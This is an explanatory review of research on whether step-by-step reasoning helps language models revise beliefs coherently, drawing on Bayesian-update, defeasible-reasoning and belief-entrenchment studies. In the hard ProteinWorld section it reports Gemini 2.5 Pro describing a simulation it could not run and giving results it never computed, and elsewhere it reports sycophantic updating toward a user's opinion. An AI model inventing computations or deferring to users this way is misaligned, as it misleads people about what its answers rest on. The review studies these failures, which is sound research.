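# Whether step-by-step reasoning improves the coherence of language-model belief revision

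## What coherent belief revision is and how reasoning enters it

Belief revision means changing a belief to take account of new information. Logicians and statisticians developed theories of how it should work long before anyone applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now ask these models questions whose answers should change as facts come in, such as a diagnosis after a test result or a forecast after a news report. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes thousands of words. That reasoning might help a model change its answer in proportion to the evidence, or it might only supply arguments for an answer the model would have given anyway. In either case, it might leave out what actually influenced the answer.

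Here, a model's "belief" is the answer or probability it gives for a claim when asked in a specified way. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy (the tendency of a model to side with its user), treat such probabilities as behavioural commitments and assume nothing about the internal states behind them. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.70, then 0.95 after the user voices an opinion, its output has changed regardless of what happened inside the model. The prior is the belief before a piece of evidence or a stretch of reasoning, and the posterior is the belief after it.

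### Bayes' rule

Given a prior and some evidence, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 0.30 becomes 3 to 7. It also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, the posterior odds of a claim H after evidence E are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

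$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Take a patient with a sore throat and the claim that the infection is bacterial, with a prior of 0.30. A test comes back positive. The test is positive for 80% of bacterial infections and for 20% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Four times that is 1.71, and odds of 1.71 amount to a probability of 1.71/2.71, about 0.63. (The tempting answer of 0.80 ignores the prior altogether.)

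A model that answers 0.45 has moved in the right direction but not far enough. It has multiplied its odds by 1.9, as if the positive result were only about twice as probable with a bacterial infection as without one. A model that answers 0.90 has multiplied its odds by 21, treating a middling test as close to proof. These errors compound as evidence accumulates. After a second, independent positive test, the correct probability is 0.87, but multiplying by the same factors again would give 0.61 and 0.995.

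Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the size of such changes over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and context. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of the factor by which a model's odds changed to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1. Every model's slope was below 1, and the ten slopes they list ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48. In the throat example, slopes in that range would produce answers between 0.39 and 0.46. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, had only been pre-trained and did no written reasoning, so the result is a baseline that may not hold for current systems.

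The figure of 0.63 is only as accurate as the prior and likelihood ratio used to compute it, and experimenters get those in different ways. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models classify proteins in an invented world and stated its probabilities in the prompt. Atwell and colleagues had no such numbers for moral judgements or for how a conversation would end, so they asked the model for its own prior and two likelihoods, computed the posterior that follows from them, and compared it with the posterior the model stated. This second method needs no ground truth, but it checks only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other, so a model with an absurd prior can pass.

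### Revision without numbers

Most evidence comes without a likelihood ratio. The non-numerical counterpart of Bayes' rule is defeasible reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as reasoning whose argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. An extra premise can remove a conclusion in defeasible reasoning, but never in deductive logic. For example, if Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, we can conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

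The penguin fact is a reason to believe the opposite of the original conclusion, which the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater. He called a fact that only casts doubt on the step from premises to conclusion an undercutting defeater. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, took an example from research on human reasoning for their test set Belief-R that seems to fit the second description. The premises are that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The conclusion is that she will study late in the library. If a new premise says that she will study late there if the library stays open, the expected answer becomes that she may or may not, since the library might close. If the new premise is instead that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion should stand,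 because textbooks are another reason to go and don't weaken the first. In Bayesian terms, an irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

So a model can fail either by dropping its conclusion at every new sentence or by never dropping it. In strict logic, the premises still entail that she will study late in both versions. The expected answer in the library case therefore depends on a common-sense reading, which Wilie and colleagues settled by majority vote among human annotators.

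### What counts as reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to 2022 and distinguishes it from the later practice of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

Training a model to reason changes its weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a rule-based program checks each final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. The reward depends on the final answer. It does not score whether a sentence halfway through describes what influenced the model, or whether confidence rose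 by the right amount along the way, so if either property appears, it is a by-product.

Thinking mode is a switch that turns such reasoning on or off in the same model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, built the switch by fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user turns thinking off, the software places an empty reasoning block before the answer, and the model has learned to respond directly after it. The switch is convenient for experiments because both modes share every weight, whereas two different models may differ in size, data and training.

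Turning off a model's thinking mode does not always stop it from reasoning. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With thinking off, it still wrote about 2,700 tokens per problem and got 17% right. With thinking on, it got 74% right, and the three models they tested in that mode averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) likewise found that the switch suppresses reasoning only in part. A "no reasoning" score on a mathematics problem may therefore come from a model that showed its working in the answer. Filbry and colleagues prevented this by allowing only the tokens needed to print the probabilities.

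### How to read a belief

Researchers have three main ways of getting at a model's belief, and these can yield three different numbers for the same claim.

At each step, a language model directly computes a probability for every possible next token, and anyone with access to those values can read them. Imran and colleagues gave models the words "My favourite author is" and compared the probability of "William Shakespeare" with that of "Jane Austen", with and without an earlier sentence about liking social observers. However, these probabilities measure how likely a string is to come next, so they depend on a claim's wording as well as its content. Imran and colleagues leave open whether they match the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

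The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number. This works on any model, even if the developer hides its token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before answering. Atwell and colleagues asked for a percentage, and also asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true.

He and colleagues trusted neither token probabilities nor self-reports, so they used GPT-4o as a judge to read each step of another model's reasoning and score the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. A judge can follow a belief through the reasoning without interrupting it, whereas a forced answer cuts the reasoning short and a probe needs access to the model's internal activations. But the judge scores how confident the text sounds, and a model might argue at length for a claim and still state 0.40 when asked. To check the judge, He and colleagues compared its scores with those of two people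 and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, on only 20 and 18 problems.

The evidence conflicts on whether a model's stated probabilities or its token probabilities deserve more trust. Atwell and colleagues cite evidence that stated probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that claims given 70% come true closer to 70% of the time, and *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) repeats the finding for models trained to chat. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that concluded the opposite, finding stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Differences between models may explain part of the conflict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from many different responses and found that a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but clearly less for weak ones.

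*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model acts on the probability it states. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.30 probability of bacterial infection, then recommends antibiotics for only the thirty who have one. The recommendations contain information about who is infected that the stated probability does not, so 0.30 cannot have been the full belief behind them.

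Coherence also depends on whether the questions share a chat. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked the answers against elementary rules, such as the rule that a broader event cannot be less probable than a narrower one it contains. When each question was asked in its own chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for the smaller Gemma-4-31B. A prior from one chat and a posterior from another may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

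### Accuracy, coherence and faithfulness

Discussions of reasoning models often conflate three questions: whether the final answer is right (accuracy), whether the belief changed in the direction and by the amount that the evidence warrants (coherence), and whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer (faithfulness). The throat patient example shows that an answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, if we count an answer as right when its probability is on the correct side of one half.

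Suppose the infection is bacterial. A model raises its probability of a bacterial infection from 0.30 to 0.90 after the positive test and writes that the test was decisive, but it gives 0.90 only when the user has mentioned being sure that the infection is bacterial. The model's answer is accurate, but the increase is too large, and its explanation omits the user's remark, which contributed to the increase.

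Suppose instead that the infection is viral and another model revises its probability to 0.63. The revision is coherent because it is exactly the warranted change, but the answer is still wrong. The model's written explanation is also unfaithful. The model attributes the change to the patient's fever, but deleting the fever from the prompt doesn't affect the probability, while deleting the test result does.

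Reasoning can also be faithful when both the revision and the final answer are bad. In the bacterial infection example, a model might misread the 20% as the chance that a patient with a positive test has an infection, write that down, and lower its estimate to 0.20. Correcting the misreading changes the answer, so the text truthfully reported what caused the revision.

Such splits occur in real experiments. Without reasoning, the more recent models that Filbry and colleagues tested often picked out the likeliest protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so a test that recorded only the top choice would have missed the error. In a harder version of the task, a good answer required a numerical simulation that the models could not run, but they still reported simulation results in their written reasoning.

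A model can reach a coherent probability by accident. Atwell et al. describe models that change their beliefs too little but are also sycophantic, so the user's opinion happens to push them closer to the correct posterior. For example, a model that would have stopped at 0.45 reaches 0.63 because the user sounded sure. Atwell et al. call this being right for the wrong reason. A single change of the right size therefore proves little until someone varies the evidence and the user's opinion separately. He et al. similarly object that accuracy scores cannot distinguish a model that weighed the evidence from one that recalled an answer from its training data.

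Researchers disagree about how reasoning affects belief revision. Filbry and colleagues argue that it helps by letting a model work out how far the evidence should shift its belief, where an immediate answer gets the amount wrong. By contrast, He and colleagues argue that reasoning pushes a model further towards the side it already favoured. A third view is that the written reasoning does not reliably show what changed the answer, whether or not the change was good.

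## The case that reasoning makes revision more coherent

Updating a belief correctly requires calculation, and a model that must answer immediately can do very little of it. The model produces each token with one pass through its network, which limits the computation that can go into a short answer. Written reasoning adds passes, and each new pass can use the intermediate results already in the text. The sore-throat example took four steps of arithmetic for one claim and one test result. With eight candidate explanations and six test results, the model would have to work out 48 likelihoods before it started multiplying.

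If this argument is right, models that answer at once should get the direction of an update right more often than its size, because the direction often needs no arithmetic. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *BayesBench*. They showed 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, to seven open models that wrote no reasoning, and read off the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate after *t* flips with *n* heads is (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2), so 75 heads in 100 flips should give 0.745. The models' estimates for coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 moved apart as they should, but the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' often went most of the way to 0 or 1. Some of that overshoot may have come from the prompt, which asked for a prediction of the next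 flip. A model that simply picks the likelier side will put nearly all its probability on that side, even if it doesn't treat the coin as certain to land that way.

### Two guessing games

Filbry and colleagues ran the most direct test of the argument, using two games in which a program can compute what the model should believe.

In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify an invented protein. The prompt lists the possible classes, with names like Xylocorein and Nebulase, and gives the average and spread of several hidden attributes for each class. It also includes a prior and the results of every experiment so far. The model must then give a probability for each class. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same numbers, and the researchers score the model against its answer, the "Bayesian oracle." Since the names are new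 and the numbers random, the model can't recall the answer from its training data. The researchers generated five worlds of eight classes and made each class the true one once, for a total of 40 runs of up to six experiments each.

The other game is 20 Questions, played with 40 animals and no stated probabilities. The model keeps a list of candidate animals, and after each yes-or-no answer it rates how well each candidate fits everything learned so far. To build the oracle, the researchers asked the same model about one animal and one question at a time (for example, how likely the answer to "Does it swim?" is to be "yes" for a platypus) and combined those probabilities with Bayes' rule. Comparing the ratings with the oracle therefore tests whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other, so a model with mistaken beliefs about platypuses can still score perfectly if it applies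 them consistently.

Five open models played both games without reasoning. Three of them, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, have a reasoning mode and played again with it on. Each of these three comparisons uses the same weights with reasoning on and off.

### Measuring the distance from the oracle

Filbry and colleagues measured how far a model's probabilities lay from the oracle's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For oracle probabilities *p* and model probabilities *q* over the same list of hypotheses, it is

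$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is zero when the two lists match and grows as they separate. Natural logarithms give a result in units called nats. In the throat example, the oracle gives 0.63 to a bacterial infection and 0.37 to the alternative. For the overconfident model that answered 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is

$$0.63\ln\frac{0.63}{0.90}+0.37\ln\frac{0.37}{0.10}\approx -0.22+0.48=0.26 \text{ nats}$$

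The model that answered 0.45 scores only about 0.07. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to a bacterial infection would score about 4.5, and that score is finite only because the researchers replaced zeros with one in a million.

They chose this measure because it penalizes ruling out a hypothesis that could still be true. Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplication, so a hypothesis assigned zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence comes later, whereas one kept too long can still be ruled out.

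A second measure, the posterior-mass gap, shows how much the model's errors lower the probability it gives the true answer. After each update, a program calculates which experiment would be most informative given the model's current beliefs, and picks that one next. Bad beliefs can therefore lead to less useful experiments as well as a worse current answer. For comparison, the researchers ran the oracle separately from the same start and let it choose its own experiments. The gap is the probability the oracle gave the true answer minus the probability the model gave it. If the oracle ends at 0.95 on the right protein and the model at 0.60, the gap is 0.35. A model can beat the oracle in a single run by jumping to a conclusion that happens to be right, so only the average over many runs means much.

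### What reasoning changed

Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the oracle within a few experiments in both games, and every posterior-mass gap rose above 30 percentage points. By the end of 20 Questions, the weaker models assigned almost no probability to the right animal.

With reasoning on, the three models' divergence stayed close to zero in the simple ProteinWorld however many experiments they were given, and Gemma-4-31B performed about as well as the oracle throughout. In 20 Questions, divergence fell sharply for all three, though not to zero, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

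A small ProteinWorld problem illustrates the difference. Four proteins each have a prior of 0.25, and an experiment gives a reading of −1.47 for one attribute. Xylocorein averages −0.78 on that attribute, Cryovitin −0.12 and Nebulase 0.94. Cryovitin's average is closer to the reading than Nebulase's, but its values vary so little that −1.47 is more than ten standard deviations away. Cryovitin is therefore effectively ruled out, while Nebulase remains barely possible. The fourth protein is also too far from the reading to be plausible.

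Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B correctly assigned zero probability to Cryovitin and the fourth protein and ranked Xylocorein above Nebulase. But it gave those two probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, while the oracle gave 0.967 and 0.033. The reading was about 29 times more probable for Xylocorein than for Nebulase, but the model's answer implied a ratio of only 1.8. With reasoning on, the model wrote out the formula for each protein's likelihood, worked through the squares and exponentials, and gave 0.967 and 0.033.

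This is good evidence that reasoning helps by giving the model room to calculate, because the immediate answer failed only at the step that needed arithmetic. The errors that remained with reasoning also look like calculation errors. Filbry and colleagues found slips in the long arithmetic and cases where a model ran out of its token allowance before it had made the probabilities add up to one, but no misunderstanding of Bayes' rule in the simple game. Models also often wasted thousands of tokens checking a posterior that was already correct.

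The ProteinWorld comparison is also cleaner, because both modes answered the same prompt by stating probabilities and only the reasoning differed. In 20 Questions, the researchers read token probabilities when reasoning was off and asked for stated probabilities when it was on, for both the model's ratings and the numbers behind the oracle. These methods can give different results, so some of the improvement in 20 Questions may come from the change of method. Forcing a "Yes" or "No" answer can easily produce token probabilities near 0 or 1, where mismatches greatly increase the KL divergence.

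The near-zero divergence in ProteinWorld also bears on the opposing view of He and colleagues, because any push towards the side a model already favoured would have shown up as distance from the oracle. However, ProteinWorld is close to a textbook exercise. The prompt contains every number and a formula gives the answer, so a model has little room to favour one side.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also found a benefit from reasoning, though it measured only accuracy. It compared models in a different game, where players gather evidence over several rounds and then choose an answer, with a 25% chance of guessing right. In all eight configurations with extended reasoning, models did better when they had more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Models without reasoning gained about 3 points, a difference of 37.1. A model can succeed by ranking the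 options correctly, so the result is little evidence of whether it assigned them the right probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether developers still need to compute the belief update outside the model. BED-LLM, an earlier system for 20 Questions, asks a model only for the probability of a "yes" given one animal and one question, and does the rest in ordinary code. The researchers rebuilt it and compared it with a single prompt that told the same three reasoning models to carry out the whole procedure. With the single prompt, the models identified animals about as well as BED-LLM did, and better at some stages. BED-LLM's developers had found their system clearly better with older models. The new comparison did not include a version with reasoning off, so the change could be due as much to better models as to reasoning.

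### When the calculation doesn't fit in the text

If reasoning helps by giving the model room to calculate, it should stop helping when the calculation is too long to write out. Filbry and colleagues built a hard version of ProteinWorld that requires such long calculations. The hidden attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. No formula gives the likelihood, so the practical method is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many thousands of random examples of each protein and averaging how well they fit the result.

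Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no tools, set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. According to the summary of its reasoning that Google's interface returns, it then described sampling as though it could run code, and gave an answer. In a worked case with four proteins, two experiments and equal priors, the answer was badly wrong:

| Source of the answer | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
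|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Gemini, reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Gemini, reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |

The two experiments were weak evidence, so the correct posterior stayed near the prior of 0.25 each. Gemini's answer had a divergence of about 1.07 nats. It would have done much better to ignore the evidence and repeat the prior, which would have given a divergence of about 0.04 nats.

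When told not to simulate, Gemini stopped inventing a simulation but made a different mistake. It reasoned from each protein's average values, ignored how much they vary, and so ruled out two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 0.42. That answer scored nearly 5 nats.

When the researchers let Gemini run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its divergence and posterior-mass gap both fell close to zero across the 40 runs. In the worked case, its program drew a million samples per protein while the oracle drew 30,000, so the small differences that remain in the table may be sampling error in the oracle.

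The model's understanding was the same with and without code, and only its means of calculating changed, as the argument predicts. This result also limits the claim that reasoning improves updating, because a model with room to write but no way to do the calculation may still produce an exact-looking posterior. Gemma-4-31B, however, recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to a rough approximation. The researchers didn't run Gemini on the hard version with reasoning off, so we can't tell from their results whether its reasoning was worse than an immediate answer.

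### Bets that are certain to lose

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities follow the rules of probability, using an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a person treats their probabilities as fair prices for bets, and those probabilities break the rules, someone can sell them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election in one chat and gave a non-Democrat a 55% chance in another. At those prices, it would pay $1.05 for two bets, exactly one of which would pay $1.

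The researchers used ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a broader event can't be less probable than a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

Models broke these rules far more often across separate chats than within one, even with reasoning on. In separate chats, Gemma-4-31B with reasoning on gave a 70% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region by the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Reasoning can't reconcile an estimate with one that isn't in the chat. The older Qwen-2.5-32B, which has no reasoning mode, also became markedly more consistent when all the questions shared a chat. These tests therefore provide strong evidence that seeing earlier answers helps, but very little evidence about reasoning,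 because the researchers never switched it on and off here.

The tests are also strict. Any difference counts as a violation, however small, and the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so two chats could disagree by chance. In one pair of supposedly identical events, courts either "block" or "strike down" a set of postal voting rules, but a temporary injunction would block the rules without striking them down.

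### Checking rules instead of multiplying

Much everyday belief revision involves no probabilities, and there a model would use step-by-step reasoning to check which rules still apply. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this with conversations that a program generates from a graph of rules and facts. A conversation might first state that the Zibber is a tool and that tools generally contain titanium, then ask whether the Zibber contains titanium. The answer is yes. Each later turn adds one fact and repeats the question, and the model replies "yes", "no" or "unknown". The nonsense names prevent the model from using what it knows about real objects.

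The "default reasoning" set has three types of problem. In the first, new facts confirm or break a chain of general rules, as in the penguin example. In the second, the new facts are irrelevant. In the third, they come from two experts who disagree, one of whom is more reliable. In all three, the model also has to say whether each new fact strengthens, weakens or has no effect on the conclusion. A separate set, "inheritance reasoning", uses trees of categories, where a property passes down to every member unless something blocks it. For both sets, a program works out the correct answer from the graph after every turn, with specific information overriding general. The main test has 900 conversations.

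Sadhu and colleagues were looking for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. They took the turns on which a model's previous answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy when the new fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the new fact defeated it:

$$\text{Bias Gap}=\text{accuracy on supporting facts}-\text{accuracy on defeating facts}$$

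They also measured anchoring, the share of cases in which the model ended on its first answer and was wrong, counting only cases where the correct answer changed between the first turn and the last.

The researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and on:

| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning: accuracy on supporting facts | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Default reasoning: accuracy on defeating facts | 0.31 | 0.87 |
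| Default reasoning: Bias Gap | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Default reasoning: anchoring | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Inheritance reasoning: Bias Gap | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Inheritance reasoning: anchoring | 0.22 | 0.004 |

In default reasoning, the model answered correctly on fewer than a third of the defeating facts with thinking off and on 87% with thinking on. About a seventh of the narrowing in the gap between its accuracy on supporting and defeating facts came from the model getting worse on supporting facts, and the rest came from improvement on defeating ones. The prompts told models to output only the answer word, so with thinking off they answered immediately, without written reasoning that could confound the comparison.

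Thinking also helped the model keep its answer when it should. In the hard category trees, its accuracy after facts about an unrelated branch rose from 68% to 94%. If thinking had only made the model more likely to change its answer, accuracy on those turns would have fallen.

### A reasoning model that keeps the gap

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the only other reasoning configuration in the study, had a Bias Gap of 0.67 at its default reasoning setting, the same as Qwen3-32B with thinking off. It correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct answer about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the evidence but failing to act on it, which would mean that reasoning does not guarantee revision.

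But the rest of GPT-5-mini's results fit that reading badly. Its anchoring rate was only 0.02, so it almost never ended on an outdated first answer, and it got 99.7% of the defeating facts right on inheritance reasoning.

The instructions may explain the difference. In the inheritance prompt, "no" is the answer if something explicitly blocks the property, and "unknown" is the answer if the model can't tell. The default-reasoning prompt offers the same three answers without defining them. Yet the program may write a defeating fact as a statement that an object is an exception to the rule, and the answer key still has "no". Someone who learns only that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools and titanium could reasonably answer "unknown", since the fact removes the reason for thinking it contains titanium without showing that it doesn't. If GPT-5-mini did this, it revised its belief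 but was marked wrong for answering "unknown" instead of "no". Counting how many of its wrong answers were "unknown" would show whether this happened.

A small gap doesn't require step-by-step reasoning either. Three of the Gemma 4 models, run without it, had gaps between −0.01 and 0.09 on default reasoning.

### Other explanations for the Bias Gap

A habit of saying "yes" would produce the same gap as confirmation bias. A model that always answers "yes" is right whenever the new fact supports the conclusion and wrong whenever it defeats the conclusion, which gives a gap of 1 even though the model never weighs evidence against its beliefs. The two explanations could be separated by looking at turns where the model's previous answer was "no" and the new fact supports the conclusion. Confirmation bias should keep the answer at "no", while a yes-habit should change it to "yes". The study's scheme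 for sorting turns excludes these cases from the analysis, so thinking may have only removed a yes-habit in Qwen3-32B. That would still make its belief revision more coherent, because the model now withdraws conclusions that the evidence has defeated, but it would be little evidence that reasoning makes a model fairer to evidence against its own view.

Sorting turns by each model's own previous answer creates a further problem because it tests models on different turns. Suppose a fact defeats a conclusion and a later fact restores it. A model that wrongly stayed at "yes" gets the later turn right by keeping its answer, and the turn counts as a success with supporting evidence. A model that correctly moved to "no" has that turn excluded. Models that fail to revise can therefore gain easy successes that inflate their gap. The counts in the analysis of effect labels are consistent with this,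 since Qwen3-32B had 1,226 supporting turns with thinking off and 849 with it on. This inflation can't explain the main result, though, because the rise from 31% to 87% is on defeating facts.

The order of the questions matters too. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked a model first whether the conclusion held and then what effect the new fact had. When they reversed the order for six models without reasoning, the gap rose from −0.01 to 0.26 for one Gemma model and from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. They didn't try the reversed order on either reasoning configuration, so nobody knows whether the gap with thinking on would stay near zero. They list the small number of reasoning configurations as a limitation. In effect, the evidence that thinking removes the bias comes from one model in one question order.

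*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. Turning thinking on did not make Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Qwen3-32B any better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones.

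## The case that reasoning defends the answer a model already holds

In ProteinWorld, the prompt gave the model every number it needed, but most questions don't. A model asked whether a ceasefire will last until spring must choose which considerations to write down, and the answer it already leans toward may affect its choice.

The argument starts from the fact that a model picks each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. If the question alone makes it lean towards "yes", it also becomes more likely to write sentences that support "yes", and each one influences what it writes next. A slight lean can produce a page of reasons, but the model would have written much the same page if the ceasefire were about to collapse. The page's likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, so it should barely change the odds. A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.85 because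 of that page has counted its initial lean twice.

A single example can't prove that reasoning defends the answer a model already holds, because a model whose confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.85 may have thought of a good argument. He et al. therefore looked across many questions for belief entrenchment, their term for a systematic tendency to move further towards the side one already favours, whatever the evidence.

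### Why a rational update is unpredictable

A Bayesian's posterior, averaged over the evidence that might turn up, equals the prior. Before the test, the throat patient has a 0.30 probability of a bacterial infection. The test will come back positive with probability 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38, which would raise the estimate to 0.632. It will come back negative with probability 0.62, which would lower the estimate to 0.097. Weighting each posterior by its probability gives 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.30, the doctor's original estimate. If she had expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it before running the test.

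Statisticians call this the martingale property. If *b* is the prior and Δ*b* the change in belief, then

$$E[\Delta b\mid b=p]=0\quad\text{for every } p$$

The same goes for thinking. A model that can tell at 0.70 that ten more paragraphs will probably take it to 0.80 should answer 0.80 now. Researchers had already used the property to test whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would, in *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*; He and colleagues applied it to written reasoning. They fitted a straight line to a model's priors and updates over many questions:

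$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon$$

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of the update and the prior, divided by the variance of the prior. For a Bayesian, the update averages zero at every prior, so it averages zero overall, and so does the update multiplied by the prior. That makes the covariance zero:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b,b)=E[\Delta b\cdot b]-E[\Delta b]\,E[b]=0$$

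A made-up example with three questions shows how a positive score arises. A model starts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ends at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so its updates are −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Its priors differ from their mean by −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Multiplying each update by the matching difference and adding the products gives 0.02. The squared differences add up to 0.08, so the slope is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. The positive slope means that the direction of this model's updates could have been predicted from its priors.

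But the slope doesn't by itself show that beliefs moved away from the middle. A model that goes from 0.3 to 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.60 and from 0.7 to 0.85 also has a slope of 0.25, yet its belief on the first question moved toward the middle. Telling the two models apart also requires β₀. The slope can also be zero when updates are perfectly predictable, as with a model that raises every belief by 0.1.

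### Fifty-four slopes

He and colleagues chose questions that a model can't answer from memory. For forecasting, they took questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where people predict future events. For matters of opinion, they used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post strongly held views and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the model played the area chair of a machine-learning conference and accepted or rejected a submission after reading the abstract, the reviews and the replies.

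The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick with no system prompt, a critical-thinking prompt and a prior-conforming prompt. The critical-thinking prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be wary of reinforcing its existing beliefs. The prior-conforming prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. There were 54 setups with chain-of-thought prompting, each with more than 100 questions, and another 54 in which two copies of a model debated each other from opposing sides.

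With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant at the 5% level. The slopes are small, but each describes a single reasoning step. With a slope of 0.075 and no drift at 0.5, a belief of 0.70 rises to 0.715 in one step. If the same slope applied at every step, the belief would reach about 0.91 after ten steps.

The three negative slopes all came from paper review under the prior-conforming prompt, which is where one would least expect them. They also affect the averages:

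| Domain | Chain of thought, mean as reported | Chain of thought, average of the 18 listed slopes | Debate, average of the 18 listed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.143 |

The reported mean of 0.086 for paper review looks too high. The listed slopes average 0.057, and dropping the minus signs or omitting the negative slopes gives 0.086. The lower mean doesn't threaten the main finding, since 15 of the 18 paper-review slopes are positive and significant, but it weakens the claim that paper review is nearly as bad as r/ChangeMyView. The table also shows that debate slopes are lower in two domains but much higher in paper review. This complicates the conclusion He and colleagues drew from a regression over all their data, that debate reduces entrenchment.

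Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. The reported mean is 0.072 under the critical-thinking prompt, compared with 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 under the prior-conforming prompt, with margins of ±0.014 to ±0.018. The prompts made the clearest difference in forecasting, where the listed chain-of-thought slopes average about 0.018, 0.031 and 0.062 in the same order.

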